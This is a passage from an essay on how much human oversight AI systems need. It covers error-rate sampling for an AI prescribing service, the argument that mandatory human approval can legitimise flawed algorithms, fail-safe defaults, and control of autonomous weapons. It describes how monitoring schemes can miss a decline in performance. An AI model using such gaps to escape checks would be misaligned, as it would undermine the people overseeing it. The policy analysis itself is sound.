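The number of patients triggers each change. Doctors begin with process control over every prescription and end with something closer to outcome control, because they can use a weekly sample to judge how the system is doing overall but not to stop a particular mistake.

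The track record becomes stronger evidence as it covers more prescriptions. If the first 100 contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 without an error, it is probably below 0.6%. For an acne cream, that may well be low enough, since a patient whose skin reacts can usually stop using it. For blood-pressure pills, an error rate of 0.5% could mean a broken hip for one patient in every few hundred, so Ruth's clinic would need a much longer record or firm dose limits. The case for loosening oversight therefore depends as much on the short list of mild treatments as on the track record.

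The figures also hold only if doctors notice the errors. If they catch only half, a clean record proves much less. And 500 ordinary cases contain few rare ones, such as a patient with an unusual allergy.

A weekly sample can also be slow to reveal a decline. Suppose a doctor checks 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rises to 2%. The chance of finding at least one error in the sample is only 33% in the first week and 80% over four weeks. The sample should therefore be larger if the AI treats more people each week, and the count should start again when the company replaces the model, since the old record belongs to a different system.

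The rules must also allow oversight to be tightened again. In *HAIF*, Bara (2026) proposes tiers of autonomy for AI in office teams, with measurable criteria for moving a task up or down. He has not yet tested the framework in the field, but he identifies a problem that any such scheme will face. As the AI becomes more capable, checking it becomes harder to justify, even though the checks matter more as people rely on it. For example, a manager who finds no errors in 40 samples in a row will want to skip the next check.

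### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In the passages that Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, he says people can't do what these rules expect of them, so the rules leave an algorithm's flaws in place while helping governments justify using it.

Requiring human approval can make an unreliable program seem acceptable even when many of its errors remain. Suppose a welfare office buys a program that wrongly accuses one claimant in ten of fraud. The office would probably not let it stop payments by itself, but might accept it if an officer had to confirm each accusation. If officers catch half of the mistakes, they still confirm false accusations against one claimant in twenty, and the office can blame the officer who signed each one.

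Catching half of the mistakes is much better than catching none if the office would have used the program anyway, but Green argues that it might not have. Judging an oversight rule means comparing the result with what would have happened without the rule, and sometimes the office would not have used an algorithm at all.

Green would shift the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the plan and reject it. In the welfare example, the office would have to publish the one-in-twenty figure before accusing anyone.

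Canada already does part of this. Departments must publish their impact assessments, experts review the riskier systems, and ministers must approve those at level IV. But a department meets the requirement for human involvement by having an officer make the final decision, no matter how many errors the officer misses. A review committee can reject a bad program, but it can't catch a mistake in one claimant's case, such as a refund from her landlord being counted as "undeclared income". People still need someone who can correct decisions about them, which Article 22 is meant to provide.

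### Decisions too fast for a person

Some high-stakes decisions leave no time for human approval. A driver may need a second and a half to react, and in that time a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 42 metres. Automatic emergency braking would be useless if it had to wait for the driver's permission. EU law requires new cars to have it, and so requires less human involvement at the moment of action, even though the decision can kill someone. People exercise control earlier, when engineers test the brakes and regulators set the standard.

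Liu and Xu require a person to make the decision in every high-risk case, although they acknowledge that autonomous systems can act too fast for people to supervise directly. Kandikatla and Radeljić accept that human review can delay urgent medical treatment, but argue that oversight should be proportionate to risk. That principle gives no guidance in an emergency, because delaying treatment is itself a risk.

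Regulators often rely on a safe default instead. IMDA recommends blocking an agent's action if nobody is available to approve it, and Article 14 provides for a safe halt. Doing nothing is usually safe when the action is making a payment or deleting a file, but not when a car is about to hit a pedestrian or Ruth's blood pressure reaches a dangerous level at three in the morning. In such cases, whoever deploys the system has to choose beforehand what it will do if nobody responds, and should have to defend that choice before anyone depends on the system.

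### Weapons

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, raise all these difficulties: killing is irreversible, the victims have no say, and a mistake can start a wider conflict. The usual pattern would therefore require more human involvement here than anywhere else. But the civil rules don't set such a requirement, since the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

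According to Liu and Xu, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations discussions. The phrase is not part of the international law of war, and the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

Liu and Xu would allow AI only to support human decisions about using autonomous weapons. That amounts to a ban, because a weapon that leaves every decision to a person isn't autonomous. A ban is easiest to defend for weapons that target people. An operator who has watched a building for an hour can usually take another minute to decide, and she may notice a child at the window or a man trying to surrender.

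Missile defence is a harder case. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers six kilometres in 20 seconds. If a ship's crew must approve each shot, they may die before they can do so, so blocking a correct shot is as grave as firing a wrong one. The crew can still control the system beforehand, by switching it on only when they expect an attack and restricting it to fast objects heading for the ship. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has argued for a similar division, with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and limits on the others by type of target, area, duration and situation.

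Green's objection is especially serious in war. When an officer approves 80 targets a day from a computer's list, the approvals can make the list look more carefully made than it was. A rule that requires human approval would also be hard to enforce, because a drone that waits for approval looks the same from the outside as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn the first into the second. An inspector would have at least some evidence of whether a weapon had stayed within limits on where it operates or what it attacks.

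Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, and a group of experts from member states has worked on elements of an international agreement. Governments disagree about whether the agreement should be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

The wording of any agreement may matter as much as its legal status. If an agreement requires a human decision but doesn't specify what the person must know, how much time they must have to decide and what they must be able to stop, an officer given three seconds and a one-line prompt could meet the requirement.
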